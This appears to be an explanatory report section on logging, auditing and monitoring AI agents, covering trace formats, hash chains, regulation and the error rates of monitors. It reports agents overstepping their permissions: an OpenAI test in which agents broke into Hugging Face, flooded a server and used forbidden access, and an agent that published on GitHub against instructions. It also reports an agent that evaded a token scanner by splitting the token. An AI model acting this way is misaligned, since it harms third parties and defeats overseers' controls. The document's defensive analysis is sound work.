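Since then, developers have mostly extended the traces they already used for debugging. The open-source project OpenTelemetry defines a common trace format that records each step as a "span" with a start time, an end time and a link to its parent span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets the field names for agents, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets those for tool calls. The table compares these fields with the ones in Mara's record.

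| Detail | OpenTelemetry field | Whether software should fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent ID, name and version | When available |
| Request | Conversation ID, message text | ID when available, text only if the user opts in |
| User, authority and approval | None among the generative AI fields | |
| Tool | Tool name and call ID | Recommended |
| Arguments and result | Tool call arguments, tool call result | Only if the user opts in |
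| Failure | Error type | Required if the call fails |
| Data touched | Data source ID | When it applies |
| Time and parent step | Part of every span | Always, apart from the first step, which has no parent |

A company can add its own fields for the user, the authority and the approval, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret them. The standard fields for a tool call don't include the agent, which is recorded on a separate parent span, so investigators need the link to that span to identify it. If the span is missing, they may know which tool ran but not which agent called it.

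OpenTelemetry's full field list, *Gen AI*, also has a field for retrieved documents, with an identifier and a relevance score for each. If Tomas's assistant had filled in this field, the company could probably have determined whether the assistant had read the contract. But each identifier would have to point to a specific passage and still lead to the same text after two weeks of nightly updates to the index.

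Debugging traces are also often incomplete because many companies keep only a sample to save money. A company that keeps one trace in ten can still measure how long a typical tool call takes, but it will lose the trace of a harmful deletion nine times out of ten. To audit an agent, the company needs a record of every action that changes something or reads sensitive data.

The format is still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in five consecutive releases. One change renamed the field for the model's provider, so an investigator who searches for the old name could miss newer records. The conventions have since moved to their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, reports that the new repository still labels them "Development". A company that plans to keep logs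 for years should therefore store the version of the conventions with each record.

### Storage costs, secrets and personal data

OpenTelemetry makes the most informative fields optional because their content can be large and sensitive. Storing that content can be expensive and can make the log subject to privacy rules, and the engineers who read operational logs may not be allowed to see customer data.

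Most of the cost of storing logs comes from the content of each action, meaning its arguments and results. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, roughly as many as Uber, and each session has 200 actions. If the names, times and identifiers take up half a kilobyte per action, six months of records need about 180 gigabytes. If the arguments and results take up another 20 kilobytes per action, they add more than seven terabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing all of it would cost about $150 a month, a small sum for a company of that size. Log-analysis services can charge far more, so a company might keep the short records searchable and put the content in cheaper storage.

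OpenTelemetry similarly recommends that production systems with large volumes or sensitive data store the content separately and keep only a reference to it in the trace. Fewer people then need access to the content. But if someone deletes it too early, the reference will point to something that no longer exists.

If an agent passes a password as an argument, the log will contain a working password. A company can remove anything that looks like a password or key before it writes the record. It can store a key's name or number in place of the key, so that investigators can still tell which key the agent used. Automatic filters will miss some secrets, so the log needs access controls at least as strict as those on the systems it describes.

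### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues argue that debugging tools show an operator that something happened, while an audit has to establish whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. They set five conditions for this:

- *Action recoverability:* the records contain enough detail to reconstruct each relevant action.
- *Lifecycle coverage:* the records include the stages around an action, such as retries, approvals and handoffs.
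- *Policy checkability:* an auditor can decide from the records whether the agent followed a given rule.
- *Responsibility attribution:* the chain from the user to the final service is complete.
- *Evidence integrity:* nobody can change the records without detection.

In their email example, the log shows that an agent read customer records and sent a message, but it leaves out that a policy check blocked a first version and that a person approved the second. Without a record of those stages, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the policy.

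Each condition has at least one measure. For action recoverability, Nian and colleagues measure the share of actions that appear in the log separately from the share of required details it keeps for each. A log that contains 95 of an agent's 100 tool calls, but only four of the ten required details for each, would score 95% for coverage and 40% for detail.

Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier tools, benchmarks and proposals against these five conditions. None met all five, and evidence integrity and lifecycle coverage were the most neglected. They judged each work by what its paper specified, so the comparison shows what designers had planned for but not how well any product's logs would serve in an audit. Some, such as safety benchmarks, were not meant to produce audit records.

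Their scan of six open-source agent projects is also only indirect evidence, because it looked for security flaws rather than missing records. Tools that accept unchecked input from the model accounted for 64% of the findings.

Aegis is a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. In a test of 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A task with 300 calls would take about two and a half seconds longer, which few users would notice. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

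The records contained the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. They identified the program that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of delegation, so they would allow only partial attribution. The researchers used only their own tools in these tests and have not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a single working system.

They also tried to recover information after logs had been lost. Their method hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it matched 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It works only if the company set up the signal in advance, and it cannot show whether an agent broke a rule.

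### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

Complete records are little use if someone can edit them undetected. An engineer might want to hide a mistake, and an agent with enough access might delete the records of its own actions. The script that removed 48,218 files also accidentally destroyed part of the project's history.

A hash chain can expose such changes. A hash function turns any record into a short value, and changing the record almost always changes the value. In a chain, each hash depends on the current record and on the hash before it:

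*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*)

The following example uses a much simpler hash function than a real system would. It multiplies the previous hash (0 for the first record) by 7, adds the number of files deleted and keeps the last three digits. Each of the three records describes one bucket that Mara's agent deleted, and someone later changes the second record from 4,312 files to 12.

| Record | Original entry | Stored hash | Entry after the edit | Recalculated hash |
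|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 files | 120 | 120 files | 120 |
| 2 | 4,312 files | 152 | 12 files | 852 |
| 3 | 85 files | 149 | 85 files | 049 |

The original second record gives 7 × 120 + 4,312 = 5,152, so its hash is 152. The edited record gives 7 × 120 + 12 = 852. An investigator who recalculates the hashes sees that 852 doesn't match the stored 152. If the editor also replaces the second hash with 852, the third no longer matches, because recalculating it gives 049 and the log still contains 149.

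An editor who can write to the whole log can also replace the third hash, which makes the false chain consistent. To detect this, the company has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the editor cannot change it. If another department has recorded the latest hash as 149, the company can detect the edit because the false chain ends in 049.

The toy function would be useless in practice, because 5,312 files would give the same hash as 4,312. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

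A chain also cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. If Mara's agent had deleted a fourth bucket by a route that bypassed the recorder, the log would contain the same three records and every hash would match. The company could discover the omission only by comparing the log with an independent source, such as the cloud audit log, which would list four deletions.

### What Agent Flight Recorder adds

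Bindschaedler and colleagues combine a hash chain with a record of each action. The record covers the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the data and code involved, and the agent that delegated the task.

The system also condenses each batch of 100 records into one hash. It posts each hash, linked to the previous one, on a public blockchain, where the company cannot change it. This serves the same purpose as the other department's note of 149, but outsiders can check it too. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a hash chain in unchangeable storage is enough for a company's internal audits. A public record is more useful when two companies disagree about what an agent did and had not agreed in advance on who would keep the evidence.

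They tested the system with simulated tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 actions:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | With public hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a different, consistent history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain detected 90% of the edits because one of the ten positions tested was the last record, which has no later hash to expose a change. It caught every edit to earlier records. The table's last row is more important because it covers someone rewriting the whole chain. The system detected none of these rewrites when there was no hash outside that person's reach.

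The system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per action compared with plain logging. The paper's summary gives the added amounts as 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are totals, and plain logging alone took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The slowest 1% of actions took 30 milliseconds or more, because the system signed an entry for the blockchain at the end of each batch. A company could do the signing in the background. The median delay is far shorter than that of Aegis, but Aegis also sends each call to another program and checks it against rules.

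For 100,000 actions, the estimated blockchain fees were $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. If an agent takes one action per second, a batch of 100 actions takes 100 seconds to fill. Someone who takes over the computer could alter anything recorded since the last public hash. Smaller batches shorten this window but increase the fees.

Structured fields also made the logs easier to search. When the researchers looked for a particular safety check, a text search of the plain log returned 79 results, only one of which was correct. A search of the matching field returned only that result. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and planted the failures in synthetic logs, so the advantage could be smaller for an investigator using good search tools on a real incident.

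The design also has to reconcile permanent records with data protection law. People can ask a company to erase their personal data, but deleting a record breaks a hash chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content and keep it outside the chain, which contains only a hash of it. An auditor investigating three actions can receive the keys for only those three. To erase content, the company destroys the key material. The chain still works, but nobody can read the content. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies European data protection law in every case. If the content was short and predictable, someone might still guess it and check the guess against the hash.

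The system cannot detect actions that bypass the recorder. It also cannot guarantee that new records are true once someone controls the computer that writes them.

### What standards bodies and the law require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its cybersecurity centre has published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which argues that organisations need to understand how identification, authentication and authorisation apply to agents to benefit fully from them. This work could lead to shared methods for identifying agents and the people they act for, but it does not require companies to keep particular logs.

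In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to discuss how to manage the risks of agents. The meeting produced ten principles, also voluntary, which include traceable identity and auditability. Under them, developers should record inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, and companies that use agents should protect these logs from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should keep their records consistent. The logs should also include the model's reasoning and the plans it rejected, which is more than Agent Flight Recorder collects.

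Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The requirement applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used for hiring, credit decisions or critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. The records must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article requires specific fields only for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces from a distance: the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

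Providers of high-risk systems, and the organisations that use them, must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Claude Code's 30-day default would be too short for a system covered by this rule.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

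Even then, Mara's coding agent and Tomas's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, because one manages files and the other summarises prices. The agents that deleted the databases of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club probably wouldn't either. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but Article 12 does not explicitly require its log to include the delegation chain or a hash chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that the Act does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

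## Detecting and blocking harmful actions in time

A good log lets an investigator reconstruct a deletion afterwards, but a person or program has to notice the problem in time to prevent or limit the damage. At OpenAI in July 2026, detection took far too long, even though the company had security monitoring and on-call staff.

### Nine days from break-in to discovery

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security holes. Agents in the test got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks. No attacker had manipulated the agents, so the incident counts as non-adversarial even though Hugging Face was attacked. The signs below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

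| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | The agents' activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network | On-call staff linked it to a test but advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared server | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
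| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI traced them to a test and began stopping it |
| 20 July | Hugging Face recognised credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files | OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible |

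The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, and OpenAI took about nine days to detect this. Hugging Face had noticed sooner and had already replaced some of the stolen credentials. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates OpenAI's first enquiry to 16 July instead of 17 July, which does not change the detection time.

The alert on 19 July came from agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, which had no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without those actions, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out about the break-in, although Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server.

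The server failure on 4 July is a clear case of request flooding. Late that day, sustained, high-volume activity by agents made the server that supplied software packages to the test environments unavailable, and the alert came only after the service had failed. The incident is more direct evidence of flooding by agents than the public outages that people blamed on them, though OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests.

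Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. Its responders already knew on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of those messages.

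OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It claims the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after studying this incident, so catching it is an easy test. Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour with METR, did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The new rule on pausing may help more than the monitor, because the alert on 27 June came early enough but nobody stopped the test.

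Stopping everything also took time. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but OpenAI later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

### From fixed rules to whole sessions

A fixed rule blocks or flags any action that matches a pattern, such as a deletion command. Rules are fast and predictable and take little compute, but an agent can often get the same result with a different command. Zhong and colleagues found that filters that checked a command's text instead of its effect were a factor in 52 of their 290 reports.

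OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a scanner that blocked an agent's command because it contained a login token. The agent then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program ran. A rule is harder to evade if the target system enforces it. For example, Railway's API could refuse to delete a volume, no matter how the agent worded its command.

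Monitoring software can also compare an agent's behaviour with what is normal for that agent or account. This can reveal harm that nobody wrote a rule for, and it suits request floods because their volume stands out. For example, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests on 19 July. But this method can also flag harmless new tasks and miss harmful actions that look routine. Mara's agent deleted the buckets through an account that had permission to do so and may have deleted buckets before.

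A language model can read each proposed action and judge whether the user asked for it. Claude Code's auto mode uses such a model, called a classifier, to allow or block actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't read the results of tool calls either, since they could contain an attacker's instructions. But this means the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the number of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

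In the token example, each step could have looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions while the agent works. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested this by replaying a small set of situations where the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but OpenAI gives no figures. It rates everything they missed as low in severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill, which did no harm only because it timed out before it ran. Another company could easily have rated that command as serious.

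A model can also review agent sessions after they end. AiNews describes an OpenAI system in which GPT-5.4 reads the full record of each session and assigns a severity level within 30 minutes after it ends. That may be soon enough to contain a leak or find a forgotten background script, but it is too late to stop an action during the session.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. The numbers follow from two multiplications:

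true alarms = harmful calls × share of them that the monitor catches

false alarms = harmless calls × share of them that the monitor wrongly flags

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls, ten of which are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful calls. The table shows how the results depend on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless calls that the monitor flags.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Review time at five minutes per alarm |
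|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,054 | 834 hours |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | About 1,000 | 1 in 106 | 84 hours |
| 0.001% | 9.5 | About 10 | 1 in 2 | 1.6 hours |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch an average of only 0.5 more harmful calls. Reducing the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would save the reviewers 750 hours and make them less likely to dismiss a real alarm out of habit.

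Reviewing whole sessions can further reduce false alarms. If the million calls came from 5,000 sessions of 200 calls each, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of sessions would raise only about 50 false alarms. But judging 200 steps correctly may be harder than judging one, so the error rate may be higher for sessions than for single calls.

The burden also depends on who handles the alarms. Sending 10,000 alarms to a person is unmanageable, but the same number of false alarms may be tolerable if each one only makes the agent try another approach.

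### How automatic checks did in tests

Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode, which uses a classifier to check some of an agent's actions. Fixed rules allow file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder without this check. Other actions go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage then reasons about whatever the filter flags.

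| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Per million harmless calls, the second stage would reduce the number wrongly blocked from 85,000 to 4,000, but it also lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

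The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test set also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because it contains only actions that an employee rejected or somebody flagged later.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harder test. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 scenarios about cleaning up branches and files, cancelling jobs and restarting services, and varied how vague the request was and how much damage the agent could do. Of 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission, auto mode missed 115, or 81%. It also blocked 22 of 111 permitted actions.

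The fixed rules explain many of the misses. The classifier checked 160 actions and missed 70% of the harmful ones. Together with the other counts, this implies that it missed 64 harmful actions and never checked the other 51 that got through, so a better classifier would not have caught those 51.

BestHub argues that the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the stress test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. This is reasonable, but Mara's agent faced the same kind of choice among three buckets with similar names, so the 17% may be too optimistic for tasks like hers.

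In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 22 "decision models", which answer fixed questions with probabilities instead of generating text. This makes them fast enough to check every action against many rules. The test used 2,643 synthetic tool calls and compared short rules with longer ones that included examples and counterexamples. A deletion rule, for instance, has to cover permanent deletions but not a move to the trash or a note that quotes a deletion command.

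With the longer rules, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 98.2% of rule violations, up from 89.3% with the short rules, and wrongly interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Detection improved for all 23 models compared, including two general-purpose models, and false alarms fell for 21 of the 23. On scenarios written later, Jev's detection rate rose from 84.6% to 95.6%.

The system wrongly flagged 30.6% of harmless actions because it checked each action against 23 rules. Each rule wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the cases it should have passed. If these errors were independent, the rules together would flag 44% of harmless actions (1 − 0.975²³ = 0.44). The actual figure was lower because several rules often made mistakes on the same action. A company that keeps adding sensible rules can therefore cause too many interruptions, and should measure interruptions per action instead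 of errors per rule.

These results probably overstate the advantage of the longer rules. Language models wrote the test cases and labels, and the labels follow the same detailed boundaries as the longer rules, so some "misses" under the short rules may have been reasonable readings of those rules. Beno also works for Agent Approve, which builds a product with such checks. Some of the harmless actions were deliberately designed to look harmful, so the 4.8% figure is not an estimate for normal work.

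Long scripts are a weak point because a model cannot detect a deletion in a part of the script that it never receives. When Beno cut tool calls longer than 16 kilobytes to fit that limit, the share of violations that ten models detected fell from 100% to 65.2%, though only 20 calls were that long.

### How carefully people read prompts

An approval gate can also leave the decision to a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness.

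In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after at least 50 prompts.

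People caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding a human approver to auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. The experiment also used obviously dangerous commands, so it did not test whether a developer who knows a company's systems would recognise that an ordinary-looking command was about to affect the live database. Anthropic, which has an interest in users trusting auto mode, still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

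Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't give the rate of harm across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

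A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports. In 31 reports, some of which may be among those 80, the approval prompt didn't include enough information for the user to decide. A user who approves `python3 setup.py` permits everything the script does. Grigorev had the same problem when he approved `terraform destroy`.

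### A filesystem that holds changes for review

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to let people judge the effects of commands instead of their wording. It is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, and it works in four steps:

1. The agent works on what looks like the normal disk, but YoloFS stores all changes separately.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
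3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
4. At the end, the user reviews the changes and either applies or discards them. The agent cannot apply them itself.

This doesn't work for reads, because once a model has read a password, the read can't be undone. YoloFS therefore pauses the agent before it reads a file outside the approved folders and asks the user whether to allow it. The user's decision applies to the file or folder, so the agent can't get around it by using a different command.

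Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. In one, a program meant to check code for errors also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject them.

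No people took part in the test, so whether a user would have rejected them is unknown. In one of the three tasks, a script copied the source files to a staging folder and then deleted the originals, and Claude took this for normal behaviour, as a tired user might. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. Both the agent and the user would find a missing file harder to spot in a long session with hundreds of changed files.

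On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% against 98%) and needed the user less often (0.4 times per task instead of 0.9). These averages count only the times the agent could not continue without the user, so they exclude the final review. Codex without YoloFS also averaged 0.4.

YoloFS runs on Linux and protects only files that the agent reaches through it. On a Linux machine, it could have saved the 48,218 files, since the deletions would have stayed in the holding area. It couldn't have held back the deletions at PocketOS or Mara's company, because in both cases the agent sent its request to a cloud service.

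### What each control can still prevent

Alerts, approval gates and undo act at different times, so the right one depends on how fast the harm happens and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Harm | Alert | Approval gate | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion in nine seconds | Too late to stop it, but can start the recovery in time | Prevents it if the reviewer recognises the danger | Restores the data if someone notices before the time limit |
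| Loop that runs all weekend | Prevents most of the cost if someone can stop the agent | Little help if each call looks harmless | Can remove duplicate servers, but not recover the money |
| Silent read of a confidential file | Can limit the spread if it comes before the agent shares the text | Can stop the read or the later message | No help |

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and an alert that slow could have helped PocketOS only if the deletion could be undone.

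By contrast, an hour's delay in stopping a loop adds little to its cost. Suppose an agent starts looping at 18:00 on Friday and would otherwise run for 63 hours, until 9:00 on Monday. If costs build up evenly, stopping it after one hour avoids 98% of them, and after five hours, 92%. Five hours is slow for most security problems, and many respondents in the survey for Zenity said that detection and response take at least that long. The company still needs either someone on duty over the weekend with the authority to stop the agent or a spending cap that stops it automatically.

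Of the three, only a gate before the read fully prevents the harm from a silent read. If the gate fails, the company can still check messages and uploads before they leave. Once the information is public, even a quick reaction may not help. OpenAI told one of its agents to post a research result only in the company's chat, but the agent also published it on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several outsiders had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

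### The cost in delay and lost autonomy

An automatic check usually adds little delay. Jev took 120 milliseconds per action in Beno's test, so it would delay a task with 300 actions by 36 seconds. The slowest model took 6.7 seconds per action and would add more than half an hour to the same task. Checking a million actions with Jev would cost about $460 at list prices.

Waiting for people takes longer, especially if the agent works at night. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, and attributes this to fewer interruptions. But teams that adopt auto mode early may be more productive anyway, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

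When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After a false alarm, the agent therefore has to make one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to take over, or Claude Code ends the task if the agent is running without a user interface. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless calls on average to reach 20 blocks, so few sessions should reach that limit by mistake. Three mistaken blocks in a row may be more common, because an agent that tries slight variations of a harmless action can trigger the same error each time.

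Pausing work on suspicion loses more time. If a company paused an agent for 30 minutes after every alarm, the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example would lose it 500 hours of agent time for every million calls. OpenAI writes that the first version of its safeguards for long-running models was deliberately conservative, and that it has been tuning them to interrupt less. It doesn't report how often the safeguards interrupted users or how many of those interruptions were false alarms.

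A company can reduce these drawbacks by requiring human approval only for the few actions it cannot undo. At Mara's company, those would include deleting a storage bucket. She would have had three prompts to read that afternoon, and the one for `staging-media` should have shown that the bucket held 4,312 product photographs.
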